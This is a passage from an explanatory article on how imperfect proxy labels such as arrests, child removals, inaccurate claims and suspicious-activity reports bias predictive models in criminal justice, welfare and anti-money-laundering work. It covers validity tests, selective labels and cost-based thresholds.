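American health policy has paid more attention to such tools in the seven years since the finding. Congress asked a federal agency in 2020 to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses the spending case as its example of "label bias" and tells reviewers to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A federal rule (Federal Register, 2024) includes a section on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Health-care providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* (2025) called the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court later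 struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, and the US health department (HHS, 2026) told providers that the core protections remained in effect. A ban on discriminatory use gives a hospital a reason to check its labels, but the hospital still has to decide which outcome to predict.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

Judges in much of the United States see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant. The score is supposed to show how likely the person is to commit another crime, but developers usually train it to predict later arrests. Critics have long objected that police arrest racial minorities more readily, especially for drug and traffic offences. Many researchers therefore preferred to test the tools on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

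In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked whether arrests can safely be used as a stand-in for offenses. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records include incidents that never led to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate the share that did.

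| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For these crimes, police arrested White offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the opposite of what the usual criticism suggests. Much of the difference came from where the crimes occurred. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate produced a large racial gap statewide.

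Suppose two defendants, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40% chance of committing one more simple assault, and that police never arrest an innocent person. With the arrest rates above, the formula for yes-or-no labels gives a 0.40 × 0.26 = 10.4% chance of a new arrest in Memphis and a 0.40 × 0.54 = 21.6% chance in Nashville. A tool trained on arrests from both cities would tend to give lower scores to people who resemble Memphis defendants, even though the two defendants are equally dangerous. It would also underrate people likely to commit rape compared with people equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because rape leads to an arrest much less often. These tools often use previous arrests as an input, so the same error can affect both the label and the inputs used to predict it.

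Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. It isn't possible to tell which from the records, because they don't show how hard the police tried or whether witnesses cooperated. The lower rates could also partly reflect differences in how police forces record crime.

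This uncertainty makes the error hard to correct. An engineer who knew only that police over-arrest Black people for drug offences might lower Black defendants' scores for every offence, which could make the scores for robbery and assault less accurate. There is also no single correction factor for race. When Fogliato and colleagues modelled the chance of arrest from the details of each incident, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the sample. The records also omit unreported crimes. According to a national survey cited by Fogliato and colleagues, people reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019.

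### Child removals and inaccurate benefit claims

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool's main target variable is out-of-home placement, meaning the authorities later remove the child from the family. Removal is a serious step that a judge normally has to approve, so as a label it should be less arbitrary than another call to the hotline. It is also common enough to train on, unlike a child's death.

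But the label records what the authorities did, not how much danger the child was in. Some children suffer harm at home without anyone noticing, and their label is zero. Others were in real danger but also have a label of zero, because the agency helped the family and they could stay home safely. An agency may also remove a child from a poor family whose main problem was bad housing. Families who use public clinics and benefits meet more officials who might report them, so their children may be more likely to have a positive label at the same level of danger. Critics have accused such screening tools of bias and asked whether they simply flag families who deal more with social services (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). In the spending case, the proxy understated a group's need, and its members missed out on help. Here the proxy probably overstates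 the danger in some families, who then face more investigations.

The British case concerns benefit fraud. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a claim form. According to Coston, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud, which covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies. Independent investigations later found that the model made more errors for some groups of claimants, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics.

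The proxy could contribute to such a pattern. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. In the first group, 30 honest people make a mistake on the form. In the second, whose members have more complicated circumstances to report, 80 do. A model that predicted inaccuracy perfectly would flag 50 claims in the first group and 100 in the second. Its precision for its label, inaccuracy, would be 100% in both groups, but its precision for fraud would be 40% in the first and 20% in the second.

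Predicting whether a claim is inaccurate would be reasonable if the department only wanted to correct wrong payments. Inaccuracy becomes a harmful proxy when officials treat a flag as a suspicion of fraud, for instance by stopping the claimant's payments during an investigation. A letter asking the claimant to check the form would be a better response to a claim flagged as possibly inaccurate.

### Construct validity

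Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly and have to infer them from tests. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and they call the degree to which a measure captures it construct validity. Construct validity has several parts, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another.

- Content validity concerns coverage. A measure of illness that counted only hospital stays would leave out people who manage a serious disease at home.
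- Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Spending agrees with chronic conditions overall, since sicker people usually cost more, but the relationship differs between Black and White patients.
- Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't mainly capture something else. A questionnaire for depression should not do just as well at identifying anxiety.

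External validity is a separate requirement. It means that a result holds for people and places beyond those studied. For example, a tool that worked in Nashville might fail in Memphis.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. They take a four-step procedure from psychological testing and apply it to machine learning. The user states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

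A hospital could have applied this procedure, which needs no new mathematics, to the spending algorithm. The intended conclusion was that patients above the 97th percentile had the greatest health needs. This required, among other things, that equally ill patients cost about the same whatever their race. Someone would have had to check for a difference, and the $1,801 gap is strong evidence that there was one. The hospital could then have kept the narrower conclusion that these patients would probably cost the most, which is useful for planning a budget but doesn't justify giving them the places on the programme.

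### Coston's test

Coston proposes a statistical test for discriminant validity, one part of construct validity. The test checks whether a model predicts the outcomes it is supposed to predict better than an outcome it should not be predicting. It doesn't require the true outcome, so it can be used where only proxies exist.

1. The analyst chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the real goal, and an impermissible outcome. For law school admissions, good grades could be permissible and race impermissible.
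2. The analyst calibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, using cases set aside for the purpose. Scores are calibrated if, of the cases scored 20%, about 20% turn out positive. Platt scaling, the method used here, fits an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability. A raw score of 0.7 might become a 55% chance of good grades and a 94% chance that the applicant is white.
3. On fresh cases, the analyst calculates the loss for each outcome. If this applicant is white and earned good grades, the squared loss is (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 for grades and (1 − 0.94)² = 0.0036 for race.
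4. The analyst subtracts the permissible loss from the impermissible one. Here the result is −0.1989, which counts against the model, because it predicted race better than grades. A standard test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, then checks whether the positive differences across all applicants outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain.
5. If the result is statistically significant, usually at the 5% level, the model passes. If not, the test is inconclusive. The model may really be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't.

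When there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks each person's losses from best predicted to worst. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the four were interchangeable. The analyst shuffles each person's losses among the outcomes many times to see how often chance produces an average rank at least as high as the observed one. Testing several models or several impermissible outcomes raises the risk that one passes by chance, so the analyst then requires stronger evidence from each test.

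Coston tried this on data about American law students. The models used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. An ordinary logistic regression clearly passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, didn't pass either.

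The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. After calibration, a useless model that gives every student the same score would assign everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For the white students, the squared loss would be 0.07² = 0.0049 on race and 0.25 on grades. Race would seem much better predicted, although the model can't tell one student from another. Coston intends the calibration to remove effects that come only from base rates (how common each outcome is), but a large one remains.

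Other figures suggest that the ordinary model did pick up race. The AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades. The evidence is less clear for the model trained to hide race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, but correlations also depend on how common each outcome is. An analyst who uses the test on a very common or very rare outcome should therefore also run it on a model with constant scores, to see what result the base rates alone would produce.

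The second trial used COMPAS, the American reoffending tool on which *Legally grounded fairness objectives* tested its damages formula. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS passed neither test. The result for age was far from significant. Base rates may again be partly responsible, since far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that applied because there were two tests. If race had been the only test, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed.

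A pass would have meant little anyway. It would have shown that COMPAS predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race, but re-arrest is a doubtful measure of crime, for the reasons Fogliato and colleagues found. Coston makes this point too, and adds that the data cover only defendants whom judges released, an example of selective labels. The spending algorithm would probably also have passed if a hospital had treated spending as permissible and race as impermissible, since it predicted spending well. The hospital would have caught the problem only if it already suspected spending and tested it against a measure of illness.

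### A better label, several labels or no prediction

The hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results that could give the spending algorithm a better label, and Obermeyer and colleagues needed no new type of model to use them. The top group chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by the spending model. A health system that runs the programme mainly to save money might therefore prefer the old label, but the smaller share is not a reason to keep it if the purpose is to protect patients' health.

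A hospital can also compare candidate labels before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that does this with small samples. The method used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions and find the label that introduced the least racial bias. Needing so few patients would make the check practical to run routinely, but the method can only choose among outcomes that somebody has recorded.

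In the other cases, the obvious replacements also have problems. A benefits department could train on proven fraud instead of inaccuracy, but it would have proof only for the claims it had chosen to investigate. A county could use hospital records of children's injuries, which doctors create independently of the child-welfare agency. But serious injuries are rare and many forms of neglect never lead to one, so these records may be more useful for checking a model's scores than for training it. Surveys that ask people about their own offending don't rely on police data, but Fogliato and colleagues warn that most cover young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia, and may not apply to older offenders elsewhere.

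Combining several labels helps if their errors have different causes. Suppose one measure understates group B's need by $3,000 and another, based on blood tests, overstates it by $1,000. Their average understates it by $1,000. If the second measure instead understates it by $1,000, the average is $2,000 too low, which is worse than using the second measure alone. Arrests and convictions have this problem because both usually depend on the police finding the offender. Training a separate model for each label can be more informative than averaging the labels. A patient who ranks high for chronic conditions but low for spending may not be getting enough care, so a nurse could review that file first.

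An organisation can also decline to predict the outcome. This is the natural choice when nobody can find a label close enough to the harm, or estimate how far the available label is from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recounts how California voters rejected a proposal to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment after campaigners raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias. But someone still has to make the decision. A judge without a risk score has to guess who is dangerous, and may well look at the same list of past arrests. Liu and colleagues call what an organisation would do without a model, such as relying on staff judgement or giving priority to fixed categories of people, the "bureaucratic counterfactual". A fair evaluation compares the model with that alternative, and considers whether acting on the predictions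 helps anyone.

A court can also choose not to predict some outcomes. Pretrial tools typically predict both whether a defendant will miss a court date and whether the person will commit a new crime. The court itself records who fails to appear, so that label closely matches the event, although it doesn't show whether the person fled or merely missed a bus. For new crimes, the court has only arrests, which are a less direct measure. It could leave out the prediction of new crimes and keep the prediction of missed court dates, perhaps to decide who gets a reminder or a lift to the hearing.

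## Learning from enforcement records in money-laundering detection

Fogliato and colleagues could compare arrests with crimes because police also record violent incidents that never lead to an arrest. Banks have no comparable record of money laundering. If a bank's staff don't notice a scheme, there is usually no record of it.

### How reports become training data

Anti-money-laundering law is meant to stop laundering, but it requires banks to report suspicion. Banks train classifiers on their past reports. The classifiers flag customers for analysts to examine, and the analysts file new reports. The banks then train the next version on those reports, without anyone having to establish whether the customers laundered money.

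Jullum, Løland and colleagues, in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020), describe how DNB, Norway's largest bank, screened transactions between 2014 and 2016. Fixed rules raised alerts, and staff quickly checked them and closed those that looked harmless. Inspectors grouped the rest into cases, each centred on one suspect, and decided which to report. The researchers trained a model to predict whether the bank would report a transaction. Their data consisted of 603 reported transactions, 13,782 that the bank had looked at and not reported, and 13,782 ordinary ones picked at random.

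When tested on later transactions, the model found 95% of those the bank had reported with 36% fewer reviews than the existing system, and 80% with 51% fewer. The bank could therefore have reached most of the same decisions with much less work. The test can't show whether the bank would have caught more laundering, because it counted a transaction as suspicious only if the bank had reported it.

The DNB model also used earlier suspicion as an input. Eighteen of its variables described how often a customer's past transactions had led to an alert, a case or a report. Norwegian banks don't warn the customers they report, who can carry on as usual, so a bank may report the same person several times. A single mistaken suspicion can then raise the customer's later scores and lead to more reports, which look like independent confirmation.

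Dutch banks follow a similar routine. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a Dutch Banking Association white paper on the banks' experience with such models, gives three examples of labels in use: an internal escalation, a filed report and the end of the customer relationship. It says there is "no gold standard" and that more drastic outcomes are not necessarily more accurate labels. The association also suggests retraining models on analysts' verdicts about recent alerts. This helps a model keep up with criminals' changing methods only if the bank's existing controls have already detected some examples of them.

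### Selective labels

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. A lender, for example, finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, but it knows that it has no outcome for those it refused. A bank that monitors payments, however, typically records unexamined customers as legitimate, so the model is trained to treat them as innocent.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 launder money. Fifty of the launderers deposit large amounts of cash, and the other 50 use fake invoices from abroad. The bank's old rule raises an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. Analysts examine all 200 customers who trigger it and report 40 of the 50 launderers among them.

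| Customers | Number | Launderers | Reported | True rate | Rate in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash deposits | 200 | 50 | 40 | 25% | 20% |
| Many foreign invoices | 400 | 50 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A model trained on these labels gives invoice customers a score of zero, the same as the 9,400 customers who do nothing wrong, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the error. If the bank tests the model on similar labels and it flags all the cash customers, its measured recall will be 100%, although its true recall is 50%. All of next year's reports will again concern cash. If launderers move from cash to invoices, the bank will file fewer reports and may conclude that laundering has declined.

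A real bank can't identify every launderer among its customers, but the designer of a simulation can. In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) simulated 1,562,860 payments among German households, shops and small firms, of which 2,995 were criminal. A criminal payment received a confirmed label only if a simulated set of old rules flagged it and a simulated investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments, about 434, received one, and the rest were recorded as legitimate. Some of the simulated criminals tried to evade detection by waiting before they moved money on, opening new accounts and keeping amounts below the rules' limits. Their payments received confirmed labels at about half the rate of other criminals' payments.

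The best models in this simulation found 40 of the 44 confirmed criminal payments in the test data, a recall of 91%. If the labels covered 14.5% of criminal payments there too, the true recall could be anywhere from 13% to 99%, depending on how many unconfirmed criminal payments the models also flagged. The 14.5% results from how Abolfadl set up the rules and the investigator, so it isn't an estimate for any real bank. But a real bank's reported recall is uncertain in the same way, and the bank doesn't know how wide the range is.

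*AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second simulation, which varied the number of labels. The researchers worked with two Swedish banks to simulate 100,000 accounts, of which 1,850 were involved in laundering. Their models detected less laundering as labels became scarcer. The experiment tested only missing labels. False labels of "legitimate" would probably do more damage, because they teach the model that a criminal pattern is safe.

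Public agencies that choose whom to inspect face the same difficulty. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Ads* that an algorithm that selects inspections also selects its own training data. They cite research in which predictive policing software could keep directing attention to the same neighbourhoods even though the underlying crime rates were random. One remedy is to inspect some cases at random. In Brazil, a federal agency chose local governments at random for corruption audits, and researchers later used the results to calculate that a model could have found nearly twice as much corruption. They could make that comparison because the audits covered places nobody had reason to suspect.

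When the harm is rare, random checks take many reviews to find a single case. At the bank in the example, a random sample of 200 of the 9,800 unflagged customers would contain about one launderer, whom the analyst might not recognise. The Dutch Banking Association considers simple random sampling often impractical for this reason. It suggests "below-the-line" sampling, in which analysts examine customers who score just under the threshold. The bank learns more from each of these reviews because such customers are more likely to be suspicious than randomly chosen ones. But this kind of sampling would miss the launderers with fake invoices, who score zero. A bank that wants to find unfamiliar schemes therefore has to choose some customers to check without regard to their score, and accept that most of these checks will find nothing.

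Analysts also tend to review sampled customers more quickly than ordinary alerts, often without contacting the customer. A bank that combines the two sets of verdicts mixes labels based on different amounts of work.

### The Norwegian insurance study

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) tests what happens when an insurer changes the definition of a classifier's target. People can launder money through insurance by, for example, insuring a stolen car, reporting it damaged and collecting a payout that looks legitimate. The study uses claims that private customers made to Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, between January 2020 and December 2025.

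Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation. It investigates some of the others for fraud, and a few of those also for laundering. If suspicion of laundering remains, it sends a suspicious activity report to the authorities. The data contained 148 claims that Fremtind had refused and reported in this way, 1,582 that it had classed as fraud, 1,800 in which it suspected fraud but lacked the evidence to go to the police, and about 2.5 million that it had treated as legitimate.

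The models used 66 facts available as soon as a customer registers a claim, such as the customer's insurance products, earlier claims and payment history. Goldar and colleagues trained them on three targets. In the first, only the 148 laundering cases were positive. In the second, every investigated claim in the three suspicious groups was positive. The third kept all four groups as separate classes. They then measured how well each model ranked the laundering cases, regardless of its training target.

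An insurer can review only a small share of claims, and Fremtind considered 2–6% realistic. The researchers therefore scored each model by the share of all laundering cases it ranked in the top 2%, 4% and 6% of claims, averaging the three figures with half the total weight on the middle one. A model that found 50% of the cases in the top 2%, 65% in the top 4% and 80% in the top 6% would score 0.25 × 50% + 0.5 × 65% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%. A random ranking would score about 4%.

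| Target | Positive examples | Laundering cases captured | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering only | 148 | 53.2% | 1.4% |
| Any of the three suspicious groups | 3,530 | 64.8% | 2.3% |
| Four separate classes | 148, 1,582 and 1,800 in the suspicious classes | 57.8% | 2.2% |

The model trained on the broadest target found the most laundering cases, although it didn't distinguish them from fraud. It probably found more because 148 laundering examples are very few to learn from, and the fraud cases resemble them. Goldar and colleagues also report that the model outperformed Fremtind's existing rules, but the insurer did not disclose by how much.

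The average gain of 11.6 percentage points is less certain than it looks, because each of the four successive test periods contained only 29 laundering cases. One case is worth about 3.4 points, so the gain amounts to three or four cases per period. In the last period, when the models had 119 laundering cases to learn from, up from 32 in the first, models trained on the three targets captured 65.7%, 66.8% and 68.1% of the cases, a difference of less than one case. The broad target may therefore help mainly while an insurer has few laundering cases on file.

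Most of the reviews would find no laundering. Average precision, the mean of the precision measured at each laundering case in the ranking, was at most 2.3%. If the best model caught the same share of cases across the whole portfolio, staff would have to review 100,000 claims (4% of 2.5 million) to find about 96 of the 148 laundering cases. That is roughly one in 1,000 reviews, though some of the others would find fraud, which the insurer also wants to detect.

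The close link between fraud and laundering comes partly from how Fremtind labels cases. All 148 cases had first gone through a fraud investigation. An insurer can't refuse a claim solely because it suspects laundering, since a refusal might tip off the customer, but it can refuse if it also suspects fraud. The researchers restricted the target to refused claims because a stopped payout is a more concrete result than another report. They left out customers whom Fremtind had reported without a suspicious claim, so someone who buys a car with drug money and has a genuine accident would probably appear in the data as legitimate.

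Three of the investigations show how much the evidence behind a positive label can vary. In one, someone had tampered with the engraved chassis number of a sports car worth about $80,000, and the car's electronic systems contained the identity of a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary that appeared to be staged. The household's finances didn't fit such expensive possessions, but the investigator decided not to ask for bank statements, which could have strengthened the evidence. The third customer claimed for a television worth about $2,000 that a company had bought, and couldn't document how it had become his. All three cases have the same label, so a model that predicts it gets as much credit for ranking the television highly as for ranking the stolen car highly.

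None of the 148 cases is known to have led to a prosecution for money laundering. In February 2026 the researchers searched Lovdata, Norway's public database of court decisions, for the name of the insurer, Fremtind, and the Norwegian word for laundering, and found no such case. The search would miss judgments that didn't name Fremtind and cases still under investigation, and some of the claims were only a few months old. Prosecutors may also have dropped cases for lack of time or charged people with fraud instead.

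The search result means that no known court decision has confirmed any of the labels, but it doesn't show that the 148 customers were innocent. The best model captured nearly two-thirds of the claims that Fremtind refused and reported, but nobody knows what share of the laundering through the insurer's policies that represents.

### Defensive reports and closed accounts

People sometimes file reports without much suspicion. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, examined the UK reporting system in 2019. According to Goldar and colleagues, it found that financial firms without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they are complying with the law, a practice known as defensive reporting. EU rules create a similar incentive, because they protect reports made in good faith, while a missed report can still bring a fine.

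Suppose analysts file 100 reports because they suspect laundering and 300 because closing the alert would be hard to justify. A model trained on all 400 mostly learns which customers are difficult to clear, such as people with cash businesses or relatives abroad. It then raises more alerts about similar customers. Analysts may be even more reluctant to close an alert with a high score, so defensive reporting can lead to more defensive reporting.

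Feedback from the authorities could help a bank learn which of its reports were useful, but banks receive little of it. Goldar and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, *Better Information Needed on Suspicious Activity Reports' Use*, as evidence that the overall effect of the American reporting system remains difficult to assess. They also cite a 2023 study in which experienced banking professionals were no better than novices at judging laundering risk when their assessments were compared with court outcomes. If that holds more widely, a bank can't fix its labels just by giving the decisions to more senior staff.

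A bank may also close the account of a customer it suspects of money laundering. The decision depends on how much risk the bank will accept as well as on the evidence, since one bank may keep a customer whom another considers too expensive to monitor. Once the account is closed, the bank no longer sees the customer's payments and so cannot find out whether it was right. A model that uses closures as labels may therefore learn which customers the bank prefers not to serve.

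The customer could often correct a mistake but may never hear of it. The EU regulation allows limits on a person's access to information about a report, because criminals could use that information to avoid detection. The customer can still ask a data protection authority to check whether the bank handled the data lawfully, or go to court.

Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a joint statement of 2 September in which five American regulators encouraged banks to share more with customers. They confirmed that a bank can tell a customer that an account restriction or closure may relate to suspected fraud, and can ask where money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. The statement didn't change the law. A bank that asks before it reports gives innocent customers a chance to explain, which should improve its labels.

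### Unfair flagging of customers

International guidance treats certain combinations of facts as warning signs of money laundering, such as a new account held by a customer from abroad. An innocent international student can fit that description. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether a model flags such customers because of how they use their accounts or because of where they come from.

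Suppose a model flags 6 in every 1,000 payments from country A and 2 in every 1,000 from country B. An analyst changes the country of the B payments to A but keeps the customers' behaviour the same, and the model flags 3 in 1,000. The rise from 2 to 3 is the direct effect of the country. The analyst then also changes the behaviour to what would be expected in country A, and the rate rises to 6. The rise from 3 to 6 is the indirect effect, which works through behaviour. Multerer and colleagues generally regard a direct effect as unfair and an indirect effect as possibly acceptable.

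They applied the method to about 5 million simulated payments, to which they had added a country and a measure of each account's activity. They compared one model based on decision trees with two that analyse payments as a network of accounts. The added information improved one network model far more than the others, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.20 to 0.42. That model had the largest direct effects. For one country, changing only the country of the payments increased the share flagged by almost six times the baseline rate. The other network model had a higher F1 score, 0.58, and much smaller direct effects, so good detection didn't require heavy reliance on the country.

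The researchers stress that their results for particular countries are only illustrative. The customers were simulated, and the researchers inferred the countries largely from invented bank names. The simulation also had correct labels, which a bank doesn't have. If a bank's analysts have examined foreign transfers more readily than domestic ones, its model will learn to treat foreign transfers as riskier than they are. The test would count this as an indirect effect through behaviour and might accept it as fair. A bank that uses the test therefore also needs to check how its analysts chose which cases to examine.

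### When the law changes the target

A change in the law can make labels outdated even if criminals behave as before. Dutch banks currently report *unusual* activity to the national Financial Intelligence Unit, which decides what is suspicious enough to pass on to investigators. From July 2027, when the new EU regulation begins to apply, the banks will have to report *suspicious* activity instead.

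The Dutch Banking Association says the methods in its white paper work the same way for both kinds of report. This is reasonable for the techniques, but the labels may need more attention. Suppose a bank filed 1,000 unusual-activity reports last year and would have filed only 600 of them under the new standard. A model trained on all 1,000 would overestimate how many customers the bank now has to report. The bank could ask analysts to reclassify old reports, which takes time, or wait for new ones, which leaves it with little training data at first. The bank would also have to change its tests. Among other checks for a replacement model, the association suggests counting the earlier reports it would have caught, but after July 2027 that check would measure performance under the old duty.

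On 7 April 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports, proposed a rule that would change how regulators judge a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), FinCEN described the rule as a move from a process-driven approach to one that prioritises measurable effectiveness and useful information for law enforcement. According to a summary on Mondaq, regulators would generally take significant enforcement action only if a bank had no programme or there was a significant or systemic failure to maintain one. The law firm Pillsbury says the proposal also includes steps to support the use of AI.

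Three other federal regulators joined the April proposal, and the Federal Reserve issued its own in July. Morrison Foerster still described them all as proposed rules on 26 October 2026. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Appel (2026) reports in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that in early December the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this field, and two other bodies concluded that the United States was falling short in combating money laundering.

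If the rule takes effect, banks may have less reason to report defensively, because missing a single customer should be less likely to lead to a penalty. They would also have a reason to train models on whether a report helped investigators, which is closer to the law's purpose than whether an analyst filed it. But they could do this only if the authorities told them which reports had helped. Those labels would also be selective, because investigators can follow up only some of the reports they receive. An accurate report about an unfamiliar scheme might go unread and be labeled useless.

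### The case for using reports as labels

Jullum and colleagues defend report labels on the grounds that a bank's task is to decide whether a transaction is suspicious. They consider a court's later finding on whether it was money laundering irrelevant, in principle, to the bank. The EU's reporting duty supports their argument because it requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion. Training a model only on convictions would set a much higher standard of proof than the duty does.

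There is also a practical argument for training on reports rather than convictions. Convictions are rare and arrive years late, and the researchers found none in Fremtind's records. Reports are much more common, and the people who wrote them had usually examined documents and background information that a model doesn't see. A model that reproduces their judgement can apply it to every customer, even when the most experienced investigator is away.

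This is a good defence of the labels for customers whom somebody examined. It is much weaker for the rest, because the bank must report every customer it has reasonable grounds to suspect, but the label marks only those it did report. In the fake-invoice example, the 50 launderers whom nobody examined have the same label as honest customers, even if any analyst who opened their files would have reported them.

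A bank can reduce the problem by recording whether each customer was reported, cleared or never examined, instead of combining the last two groups. The DNB study gives some support for keeping the cleared cases. Without them, the model's chance of ranking a reported transaction above another alert fell from 82% to 71%. Leaving out the unexamined transactions also made the model worse in a test on all types of transaction. But that test counted every unexamined transaction as innocent, so it would have favoured a model trained on the same assumption.

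## Pricing errors and setting the threshold

Even a bank with perfect labels would have to decide how many harmless payments it will examine for each launderer it catches. It makes this decision, knowingly or not, when it sets the threshold. The textbook method is to assign a cost to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

### The cost-minimising rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from the prices. Let p be the probability that a payment is laundering, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the bank flags the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The bank should therefore flag the payment when

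(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091. If it costs 25 times as much, the threshold is 1/26, or 0.038. If a false alarm costs one unit, flagging a payment with a 5% chance of being laundering has an expected cost of 0.95. Ignoring it has an expected cost of 0.5 at the 10-to-1 ratio and 1.25 at 25-to-1, so the bank should flag it only at 25-to-1.

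The formula also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A bank that flags payments scoring 0.2 or more is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there chose that figure.

The rule assumes scores are calibrated. If 10% of payments scored 0.05 are actually laundering, a bank with a cost ratio of 10 should flag them, but the formula applied to the raw score would let them through. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because calibrated scores already reflect it.

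Engineers can also account for the costs during training, as Hanson and colleagues' invented bank did, by giving missed cases more weight or deleting some of the harmless ones. Elkan argues that changing the balance of the training data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. Applying the costs both during and after training counts them twice. Suppose a bank treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and deletes nine in ten harmless payments before training. A payment with a true risk of 9.1% now scores about 0.5, which is the right threshold for the altered data. If another team then applies the original threshold of 0.091 to these scores, it will flag payments with a true risk of only about 1%, as though a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

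Using a single threshold also means treating every miss as equally serious. In Elkan's example of credit card purchases, approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the risk of fraud reaches 15%, but a $1,000 purchase when it reaches about 4%.

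### False alarms when the harm is rare

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are laundering. Its model flags 90% of the laundering payments (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That makes 9,000 laundering payments and 199,800 harmless ones, so its precision is 9,000 / 208,800, or 4.3%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be much higher if laundering were more common.

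| Share of payments that are laundering | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 199,800 | 4.3% |
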